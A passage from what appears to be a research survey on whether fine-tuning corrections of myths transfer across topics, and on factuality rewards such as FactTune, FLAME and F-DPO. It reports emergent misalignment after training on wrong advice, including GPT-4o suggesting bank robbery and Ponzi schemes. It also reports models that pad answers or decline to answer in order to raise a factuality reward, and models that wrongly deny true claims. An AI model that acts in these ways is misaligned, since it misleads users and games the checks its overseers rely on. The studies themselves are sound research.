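| Other domains | A superstition, such as that breaking a mirror brings bad luck |
| Another dataset | Myths that other researchers collected and worded in their own way |

A model that recognises a reworded version of the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may still repeat the myth that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Transfer to another dataset is the most convincing evidence that corrections carry over, because questions in one dataset tend to share a style that the model can learn.

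Researchers have tested transfer to reworded questions the least. Joshi and colleagues and Raza and colleagues ran the main transfer experiments but report no results for reworded training questions. Indirect evidence suggests that corrections transfer to rewordings fairly easily. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that made models behave inappropriately, for example by contradicting a true statement. They then wrote 20 variants of each prompt, and the variants caused the failure almost as often as the originals. If unwanted behaviors carry over to reworded prompts, corrections probably do too, at least when the training examples are varied.

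### Truthful fine-tuning of Alpaca

Joshi and colleagues tested transfer to new topics by splitting TruthfulQA at random. They fine-tuned one version of Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and another on false answers, then tested both on the remaining 164. They also trained two control models on the same number of ordinary questions, from the trivia set TriviaQA and from MS MARCO, a set of search-engine queries. Those questions don't have common wrong answers on the web, so they train a model to answer questions but not to reject misconceptions.

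The table shows the percentage of truthful answers, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human rating | BIG-bench misconceptions, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
| True answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| False answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
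| MS MARCO | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

The gain on TruthfulQA is large by either measure, and practice at answering questions doesn't explain it, since neither control improved. The human ratings are probably more reliable, although the researchers did the rating themselves. The automatic judge was a model fine-tuned on TruthfulQA's own data, so it may give higher scores to answers worded like the ones Alpaca had just learned to imitate. Neither measure covers informativeness, so some of the gain could come from evasive answers.

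A random split can put questions about similar myths in both the training and test sets, so Joshi and colleagues also held out whole groups of TruthfulQA categories. The three groups were the "misconceptions" category (104 questions), specialised fields such as health, law and economics (283), and superstitions, conspiracies, stereotypes and similar falsehoods (104). In each case the model improved on the held-out group and did nearly as well there as a model trained on all the categories.

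Alpaca's improvement must have come mostly from using facts it already had, not from learning new ones. One training example teaches that blood type has no influence on personality, which doesn't help with a test question about whether a single day's weather reflects the climate. The small amount of data needed also supports this explanation. A fifth of the data, at most about 160 questions, worked as well as the full training set. Even without training, putting 20 solved examples in the prompt made Alpaca substantially more truthful, although ten did not.

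Transfer to another dataset was much weaker. Joshi and colleagues took statements about common misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, and turned them into questions. They removed topics that also appear in TruthfulQA, leaving 83 questions. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score by about five percentage points, or roughly four questions. Even if exactly four answers had changed and all four had improved, there would be a one in eight probability of all four changing in the same direction by chance.

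Training on false answers did transfer to BIG-bench, where it cut the score by 23.5 points. The difference from training on true answers may arise because a true answer requires the right fact, which Alpaca may not have had, while any false answer lowers the score. A larger model stores more facts and might transfer better, but it would also start from a higher score. There seems to be no direct replication on a larger or more recent model, so the main result still depends on one weak model from 2023.

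### From health myths to politics and science

Raza and colleagues tested transfer between domains by immunizing a model with health corrections only. The model then rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. They call this partial but meaningful transfer, though they also write that a set containing only health misinformation "will not immunize against political falsehoods".

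Raza and colleagues don't name the model or report how many claims in each domain it rejected before training, so the result is hard to interpret. If the political claims started in the same range as their mixed test set, 41.5% to 51%, training on health corrections raised the rejection rate by 11 to 20 points. If the model already rejected 60% of the political claims, the training had almost no effect on that rate. These claims may also be harder, because judging a remark about a budget vote takes specific knowledge. Training a model on political corrections would have shown how much of the gap between the two domains comes from the training data.

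The paper doesn't report how many test claims each domain had either. If 200 claims were split about evenly, the margin of error on each figure would be roughly 9 to 12 points, and the difference between politics and science could easily be due to chance.

The most serious gap is the false-positive rate, the share of true claims that the model rejects. A model that rejects 61.8% of false political claims would get the same score on this test whether it rejected 20% of true claims or 61.8% of them. On an equal mix of true and false claims, it would be right about 71% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, the same as tossing a coin.

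*Beyond Belief* (2026) tested, without fine-tuning, whether inoculation messages built from examples of misinformation on one topic worked against misinformation on another. The models rated the credibility of both genuine and false information, so a model that doubted everything would not look successful. Messages from another topic often worked as well as messages on the same topic, or better, although the size of the effect varied by topic and model. These changes in credibility ratings may not carry over to what a model writes when it answers a question.

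### A truthful persona from pretraining

Joshi and colleagues explain their results with the *persona hypothesis*, the idea, drawn from their probes, that a model learns more and less truthful personas. A model can form a truthful persona without labels because truthful writers may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Truthful fine-tuning would then teach the model to use this persona for every question, which would improve its answers on every topic.

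The hypothesis requires truthful writers to have something in common in the pretraining data. Nobody can rearrange the web to test this, so Joshi and colleagues built a small world of arithmetic. Each line of training text names a writer $a$, followed by an equation $x\ \text{op}\ y = z$. Every operator has a true meaning, $\text{op}^T$, and a false one, $\text{op}^F$. If the true meaning is addition and the false one subtraction, the result for 3 and 2 is 5 from a truthful writer and 1 from an untruthful one. The text follows this rule:

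$$z=\begin{cases}\text{op}^{T}(x,y) & \text{with probability } p_{a,\text{op}}\\ \text{op}^{F}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A writer's $p_{a,\text{op}}$ is the chance that they use the true meaning of an operator. Truthful writers had values between 0.8 and 1, and untruthful writers had values between 0 and 0.2. The researchers trained small four-layer models from scratch on these writers' text.

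In the main test, three writers used all four operators. In one version of the data, two of them were truthful on every operator and the third was untruthful on every operator, so a truthful persona existed. In the other version, each was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between writers. Both versions also included four more writers who used only the first three operators, ranging from untruthful on all three to truthful on all three. The test examined how the model would complete these four writers' equations with the fourth operator.

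When a truthful persona existed, the model gave the true answer for the truthful writer and the false answer for the untruthful one. Without one, its answers showed no clear pattern. It even tended to give false answers for the most truthful writer, because the most similar of the first three writers used the fourth operator's false meaning. Both versions contained true equations for that operator, so seeing them wasn't enough without a basis for associating them with this writer.

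Joshi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the model's activations just before it gave an answer. The probes recovered the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false answer 79–96% of the time, whichever kind of writer the model was imitating. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation much less often (45–48% and about 25%). The model therefore seems to compute both answers and then output one of them. If large language models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they output.

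That would help with the knuckle question, which the model already sometimes answers correctly. It would help with the goldfish question only if the model has learned the correct answer but doesn't give it. Joshi and colleagues accept that a model couldn't transfer truthfulness to topics on which it had seen no true statements.

The arithmetic experiment shows that this kind of transfer is possible, but not that it happened in Alpaca. In the experiment, every line includes a token identifying the writer, whereas a language model has to infer the writer from the text. The experiment also makes true and false answers equally easy to compute, and its truthful writers agree on almost everything. It involves no fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether corrections on some operators would change answers on the rest.

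Work on real models suggests that they represent truth in several overlapping ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect truth in one domain and tested them in others. The probes worked across most types of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and logic, but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. When the researchers used the probes' directions to steer a model's answers, directions specific to one domain worked better than general ones.

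This would be consistent with models rejecting political claims less strongly after training on health. It also suggests that a model could answer neutral questions about myths truthfully but still agree with a user who clearly believes one.

### How training on wrong answers spreads

Training on false answers also tests the persona hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should adopt an untruthful persona on every topic. Alpaca's fall to 9.8% is consistent with this. More recent work on larger models has found that such training can have effects well beyond false answers.

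Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o separately on eight datasets of wrong advice. Each dataset covered one domain, such as health, law or car maintenance, and had 6,000 user questions. Every dataset caused *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated ones. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same domains had no such effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

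Misalignment also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, so the result doesn't depend on imitating wrong answers that someone else wrote. Some of the model's written reasoning referred to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

Researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models largely restored normal behaviour.

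In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that models learn personas from pretraining text and that fine-tuning can activate them.

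The evidence that a single persona controls factual accuracy is weaker. In GPT-4o, adding the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Harmful advice and false answers can therefore come from different features, so a model that gives fewer harmful replies may still repeat popular myths just as often.

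Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After just 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, so the benefit of correct data transferred from one domain to another. The transfer was incomplete, because the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour hadn't returned to its original level after 180 steps.

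Correcting popular myths is likely to be harder. The researchers were undoing a recent change to a model and restoring good behaviour it had already learned in pretraining. The model learns myths during pretraining itself, so there may be no earlier, more truthful state to return to. The wrong advice was also deliberately wrong, whereas most people who repeat a myth believe it.

A developer should still check that the corrections are accurate. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, before the behavioural tests detected any misalignment. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which measured dishonesty, reports that 1% of misaligned examples in ordinary fine-tuning data lowered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's honesty score by 25%. The safe share of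 bad data evidently depends on the model and the measure. A fact-checking archive with a few mistaken verdicts is unlikely to contain answers as bad as those in these studies.

### A habit of saying no

Truthful fine-tuning might instead teach the model to say "no" or to doubt whatever a question assumes. In a footnote, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain false assumptions and that "no" is often the correct answer. A model could learn this habit from very few examples, and the habit would improve its score in every category, producing the same results that support a truthful persona.

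The two control datasets don't rule this out, because trivia questions rarely have "no" as the answer. Training on TriviaQA made Alpaca less truthful, possibly because almost every trivia question has a straightforward answer, which gives the model practice at accepting what a question assumes. The gain on BIG-bench might also be small because "no" is the right answer less often there, but Joshi and colleagues don't report how often it is.

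Murray and colleagues give the clearest evidence that models learn such habits. They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its fine-tuning data. About 250 of the 940,000 examples are corrections of false claims about inventions. In one, the question is when James Watt invented the airplane, and the target answer is that he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also denied true claims of the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

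To test the cause, they trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing the rejections made the models deny fewer true claims, and so did adding questions about real inventors with ordinary answers. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so adding the true examples did little to weaken that ability. The invention questions belonged to a set of about 11,000 examples that train the model to push back against users. Without the rest of that set, the model denied fewer true claims overall, which suggests that corrections on other topics also contribute to these denials.

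*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem when training adds misconceptions instead of removing them. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to imitate novice students' errors, it also became worse at problems where those errors don't apply. Mixing in correct examples largely restored its accuracy on those problems without weakening the imitation. In both cases, the model learned where a behaviour applies only when the training data also included cases where it doesn't.

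Recent, stronger commercial models have similar problems, though the cause is known only for Tülu 3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that led to unjustified contradictions. Among the final 75 prompts for each model, these contradictions appeared in 52% of cases for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search kept the prompts that worked best, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

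TruthfulQA's answers could easily teach this habit. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negative words. It distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the question. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when they removed the count of negative words. Negation is often appropriate in a benchmark about misconceptions, as the researchers point out, but it still gives a model a shortcut.

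They then tested whether classifiers built on language models would use that shortcut. They wrote 131 new questions on the same topics, each with a plain, positive true answer and a false answer full of negation and hedging. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time, much worse than guessing. When trained instead on a subset of 476 questions in which surface features barely separated true from false answers, it reached 45.0%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly when trained on the subset. On naturally worded questions, the same Llama classifier was right just over 60% of the time with either training set.

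These classifiers judged answers and didn't write them, so the experiment doesn't prove that Alpaca learned the same shortcut. But Alpaca trained on the same kind of answers. Repeating the truthful fine-tuning on the cleaner subset would be a useful check.

Raza and colleagues propose a more selective version of the habit, in which immunization teaches a model to reject the style of misinformation. They argue that this style is recognisable by its vague phrases, such as "some experts believe", emotional language and invented citations. This could explain transfer from health to politics, since false claims in both fields may sound alike. Learning to reject the style would help little with the goldfish myth, which people usually state as a plain fact. A model that relied on style would also reject true claims written in an alarming way.

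True claims that sound like myths, such as that a day on Venus is longer than its year, are the best way to tell whether a model has adopted a truthful persona or a habit of saying no. A model with a truthful persona should accept such a claim if it knows the fact, while one with the habit would tend to reject it. Neither main transfer experiment reports results for claims like this, so the habit could account for much of the transfer in both.

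### Whether the model's beliefs change

Fine-tuning might also change what the model treats as true. A developer can check for this by testing whether the model keeps a new answer when challenged, uses it to reason about related questions, and picks the same answer in a multiple-choice test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that ordinary SFT shapes a model's actions and not its beliefs. This may well be right about a few hundred question-and-answer pairs, but it is too strong as a general rule, since tens of thousands of synthetic documents can implant a false belief.

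Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* For each of 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, they fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. They then had it state claims the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light waves travel through an aether, and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also trained a linear probe to detect truth in the model's activations, scaled so that false statements score 0 on average and true ones score 1.

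For comparison, they tested a model that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice and a longer method called Open Character Training, which combines DPO with fine-tuning on the character's descriptions of itself.

| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | False claims defended when challenged | False claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
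| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

SFT changed the model's role much more than its beliefs. The trained model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it gave up most of the character's false beliefs at the first challenge. When challenged on claims that the character would have accepted and that are still true, it defended them 65% of the time.

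The bad medical advice did change how the model represented claims outside medicine. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them. For neutral claims, the rise was close to zero. Beliefs can therefore shift on topics outside the training data, but here the shift mostly affected claims with a similar harmful character. Nothing in this result suggests that correcting a health myth would change what a model believes about mirrors. (Probes may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues note.)

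Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar split between statements and beliefs in Qwen3.6-27B. They trained it on wrong answers in maths, trivia, cooking or sports, then tested it on new questions from the same domain. When the model wrote its own answers, they were about as wrong as those in its training data. When it chose between a true and a false answer, it still gave the true one a higher probability, although the two kinds of answer had become harder to tell apart with a truth probe.

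A model that gives false answers while still preferring the truth is close to what Joshi and colleagues describe, where the model has learned both answers and fine-tuning changes which one it gives. Truthful fine-tuning could use the same process to the developer's benefit, so that training on other myths leads the model to answer the knuckle question with a truth it has already learned. The model might also keep that answer when challenged, since the 70B model defended true statements much more often than false ones.

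A model that has always answered the goldfish question with the myth may have no better answer to give. At best, corrections on other topics would lower its confidence that goldfish forget within seconds, without teaching it that they remember for months. A developer can reasonably hope that corrections will transfer to questions the model sometimes answers correctly, but an important question it always gets wrong needs its own correction pair.

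## Ranking answers against an outside reference

Preference training on the knuckle question requires identifying the fifth of the model's answers that are true. People can do this, but Tian and colleagues cite a cost of about $2,000 for checking 505 short biographies. At that rate, checking the 2,960 biographies in their training set would have cost nearly $12,000. They automated the work with a *reference-based reward*, a factuality score obtained by checking an answer's claims against an outside source, in their case Wikipedia.

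### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Tian and colleagues call this method FactTune-FS, after FActScore, the existing scoring method it uses. A variant, FactTune-MC, uses the model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia. For biographies, FactTune-FS works as follows.

1. Llama-1-7B, an open model from 2023, writes ten short biographies of each person at a temperature of 1.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into *atomic claims*, which are single checkable statements.
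3. A small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking decides whether Wikipedia supports each claim.
4. The biography's score is $S/T$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims.
5. Every two biographies of the same person form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as better. Ties are left out.
6. The model being trained first learns to reproduce all the sampled biographies through SFT, then trains on the pairs with DPO.

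One example biography describes Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris in 1951. He was born in Paris, but in 1955, and he plays the cello. If the biography made only these three claims, its score would be one third.

A set of $n$ answers gives $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so ten biographies of one person give 45. The training set covered 296 people, for at most 13,320 pairs before removing ties. For a second dataset, the researchers asked six questions about each of 150 medical conditions and sampled six answers to each question. Those 900 questions, with 15 possible pairs each, give at most 13,500 pairs.

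In testing, the trained models answered questions about people and conditions that weren't in the training data. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Llama-2 7B. The chat model is Meta's own version, trained on human preferences in the ordinary way.

| Model | Biographies: correct / wrong | Share correct | Medical: correct / wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
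| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| FactTune-FS | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |

Compared with SFT alone, FactTune-FS more than halved the number of errors in biographies and nearly halved them in medical answers. It also increased the number of correct claims, so errors didn't fall simply because the answers contained fewer claims. The same training helped Llama-2-Chat less, raising the share of correct claims to 83.1% for biographies and 68.2% for medical answers.

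To check that the model hadn't just learned to exploit FActScore, the automatic checker, Tian and colleagues hired people to count the facts and errors in Llama-1's answers. By their count, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers. The medical gain was still large, though about ten points smaller than FActScore had measured. However, the human checkers also worked from Wikipedia. Their ratings show that FActScore checks answers against Wikipedia reasonably well, but they couldn't reveal mistakes in Wikipedia itself.

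The training also made the model's sentences simpler and more direct, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the FactTune-FS answers as less conversational than the SFT answers in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Fewer errors in a biography are well worth a plainer style, though a user worried about their knuckles might prefer a warmer answer.

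### How ordinary alignment makes models less factual

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by SFT on good human answers, followed by preference training for helpfulness, a process often called alignment. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that both steps could make a model less factual, as measured by FActScore on biographies written by Llama-2 70B.

| Training | Supported claims | Correct / wrong claims per biography |
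|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, with solved examples | 53.1% | 15.3 / 13.5 |
| SFT on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| The same, then DPO for helpfulness | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| FLAME's SFT, then its DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

The ordinary steps made the biographies longer and added more wrong claims than correct ones. Preference training has this effect when the reward favours detail, because a model that has no more facts to give can still invent details.

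SFT can hurt factuality because human answers contain facts the model hasn't learned, a problem Gekhman and colleagues studied. Lin, Gao and colleagues demonstrated it in a smaller experiment on Llama-2 7B. Giving the model retrieved documents when it wrote biographies raised its factuality score from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on these biographies and tested it without the documents. It scored 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for a model fine-tuned on biographies written without documents.

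DPO made the difference much larger. When the retrieval-backed biographies were preferred and the model's own were rejected, the score fell to 23.5%, with 35 wrong claims per biography. When both answers came from the model and FActScore ranked them, the score rose to 41.6%. This is strong evidence for using the reference to rank the model's answers rather than to write them. It also suggests that hand-written corrections are riskier as preferred answers in DPO pairs, though the developer has little choice but to use them for the goldfish question.

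FLAME therefore uses the model to identify which instructions need a factual answer. SFT uses answers sampled from the pretrained model for those instructions and human answers for the rest. DPO then combines ordinary helpfulness pairs with factuality pairs, which match the answer with the highest share of supported claims against the one with the lowest. The final model's biography score was 5.6 points higher than that of the ordinarily trained model, and GPT-4 preferred its answers on general instructions 51.2% of the time. Adding only factuality pairs to ordinary SFT raised the biography score almost as much but lowered that win rate to 40.8%.

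### Correcting preference data that rewards confident errors

Many developers already have large collections of preference pairs, and relabelling them is easier than starting again. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses a popular misconception to show how the existing labels can reward errors. When the question is the capital of Australia, a rater may prefer a fluent answer that names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra". DPO would then train the model towards the error.

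Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label $e$, which is 1 if the answer contains a factual error and 0 if it doesn't. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, F-DPO swaps them. It also adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)-\lambda(e_l-e_w)\,]\big)\Big]$$

After the swap, $e_l-e_w$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is false. Otherwise it is 0, and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

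The margin $\lambda$ makes F-DPO keep pushing true and false answers apart long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped. The strength of each update is proportional to $\sigma(\beta(\lambda-m))$, where $m=h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)$ is the model's progress on a pair. With $\beta=0.1$, a common choice, this factor in ordinary DPO falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when $m$ reaches 30. With $\lambda=100$, the value in the main experiments, it is still above 0.99 at that point.

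Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 45,000 pairs, some containing errors they had added deliberately. Ordinary DPO raised the rate of answers with noticeable errors in five of the seven. In Qwen2-7B, the rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8% with ordinary DPO but fell to 8.2% with F-DPO. F-DPO lowered the rate in every model except Gemma-2-2B, where it did better than ordinary DPO but slightly worse than no training. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%.

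Chaduvula and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B on 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The untrained model chose the one true option 50.0% of the time. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 47.2%, and F-DPO raised it to 58.5%. The fall was only 14 questions, and a second multiple-choice measure rose slightly under ordinary DPO, so this is weak evidence that preference training in general strengthens misconceptions. The 8.5-point rise under F-DPO is more convincing. SFT did much worse than either, at 37.1%, and even SFT on answers labelled as factual reached only 39.3%. But the answers the F-DPO model wrote itself overlapped slightly less with the reference answers than the untrained model's did. The researchers attribute this to shorter, more cautious wording.

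The labels in F-DPO come from GPT-4o-mini, not from retrieved documents. GPT-4o-mini also rated the answers used to calculate the error rates above, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. If it rated a myth as true, F-DPO would reward the myth and the evaluation would count it as correct.

### Checking answers while the model trains

FactTune, FLAME and F-DPO all collect their answers before DPO begins. As training changes the model, those answers become less like the ones it would now give. *Online reinforcement learning* instead samples new answers throughout training and scores them straight away. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

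$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. If $A_i$ is positive, training makes the answer more likely, and if negative, less likely. If every answer gets the same reward, the numerator is zero, so the model learns nothing about factuality from that prompt.

Speed was an obstacle. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that checks claims against Google search results, took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. Their reward for a properly formatted answer $y$ is

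$$r(y)=\frac{S}{T+1}+a\log(1+S)+b\cdot\mathbb{1}[y\text{ beats the original model's answer}]$$

The first term is close to the share of supported claims, the second rewards detail, and the third adds $b$ if a judge model prefers the new answer. The researchers needed the third term because a model can raise the other two by padding its answers with correct but irrelevant facts. In an early run, the model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

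The trained model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the results are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Training | Supported claims | Number supported per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, first term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
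| Online, first two terms | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, first and third terms | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO matched the main online method on accuracy, but the online method was more helpful. Most of that advantage seems to come from the third term. Without it, online training beat DPO's win rate by six points, and adding it increased the lead by another eleven.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if a checker finds nothing in the answer that contradicts the retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. The paper compares this with other training methods on Qwen3-8B.

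| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Online, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). The improvement on short questions came mostly from declining to answer, since "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full reward. On PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure subjects, the trained model declined 55% of the time. When the researchers required an answer, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model had learned when to decline but had not learned new facts.

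Later work varies these designs. *MARCH* (2026) also penalises the whole answer for any discrepancy, but hides the original answer from the checker, which must work out each point from the documents alone. That should help with myths, because a checker that has just read a plausible claim may tend to accept it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty $\epsilon$ for every claim. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct then adds $p-\epsilon$ to the reward on average, so the model gains only from claims whose probability of being correct exceeds $\epsilon$.

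### An independent comparison

The researchers who designed these methods reported all the gains above. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods, including FLAME and the online method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None performed substantially better than the original model on biographies, general factual instructions, short trivia questions or TruthfulQA.

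On TruthfulQA, the benchmark that matters most here, the untrained model answered 41.6% of the questions correctly and the FLAME version 42.4%, which is no real difference. The online version scored 23.1%, partly because it declined more questions, but it was also less accurate on those it answered. Almost all of the drop had already occurred after the SFT stage, so the retrieval-checked reward didn't cause it.

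In a separate test, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME at its original size, 70 billion parameters. It beat ordinary training on biographies by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. But GPT-4 preferred its answers 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original. The team used substitutes for the original reward models, which weren't available, and this may explain some of the gap.

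This comparison is a good reason to doubt that the published gains carry over easily to another model. It is weaker evidence that the methods don't work, because Amatya and colleagues ran each method only once, updated only small added matrices, and gave the online method about a tenth of its original training steps. They also didn't test FactTune-FS, F-DPO or the all-or-nothing reward.

### What laboratories say they use

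Meta's researchers have released the code and data for their online method. OpenAI has described its training in more general terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* lists the company's measures against hallucination, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, tools such as databases, retrieval and fact-checking subsystems. According to TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025), a summary of an interview, OpenAI changed GPT-5's reward to penalise false assertions. More recently, gentic.news reports that OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on traits including truthfulness, and that the model improved on 44 of 53 safety benchmarks.

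Penalizing false assertions requires a way to identify them. Retrieval is one possible way, but saying that OpenAI's reward works like FactTune's would be a guess.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims from GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the earlier o3. The number of correct claims per answer fell slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2. The models could search the web during this test, and they differed in much more than the reward, so the figures don't isolate the effect of factuality training.

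### When the reference is wrong or silent

A reference that repeats a misconception reverses the preference label. In the earlier knuckle example, training with correct labels multiplied the odds of the truth by 55. If the reference supports the arthritis claim, training divides those odds by 55, and the truth drops from 20% of answers to below 0.5%. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because they are all ranked against the same mistaken reference.

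Wikipedia is a fairly safe source for checking well-known myths. Open web search is riskier because many pages repeat them. Even an accurate page can mislead a weak checker, since a search for a myth is likely to find the sentence in a debunking article that states it, such as "many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". Splitting an answer into atomic claims carries a similar risk. If the extractor turns "people wrongly think it causes arthritis" into "it causes arthritis", a correct answer loses points for mentioning the myth.

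References also leave things out, which can make true claims look false. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search and against passages from the person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and switching to it changed the ranking of the methods. The checker also makes mistakes, and can reject a true claim because it misses the evidence. Where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections.

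FActScore counts a claim that the reference doesn't mention as false, while the all-or-nothing reward counts it as acceptable. If the reference doesn't cover goldfish memory, an answer that says only that goldfish remember things for months gets the same score under either method as one that says only that they remember things for a few seconds, so neither method can teach the model which answer is true.

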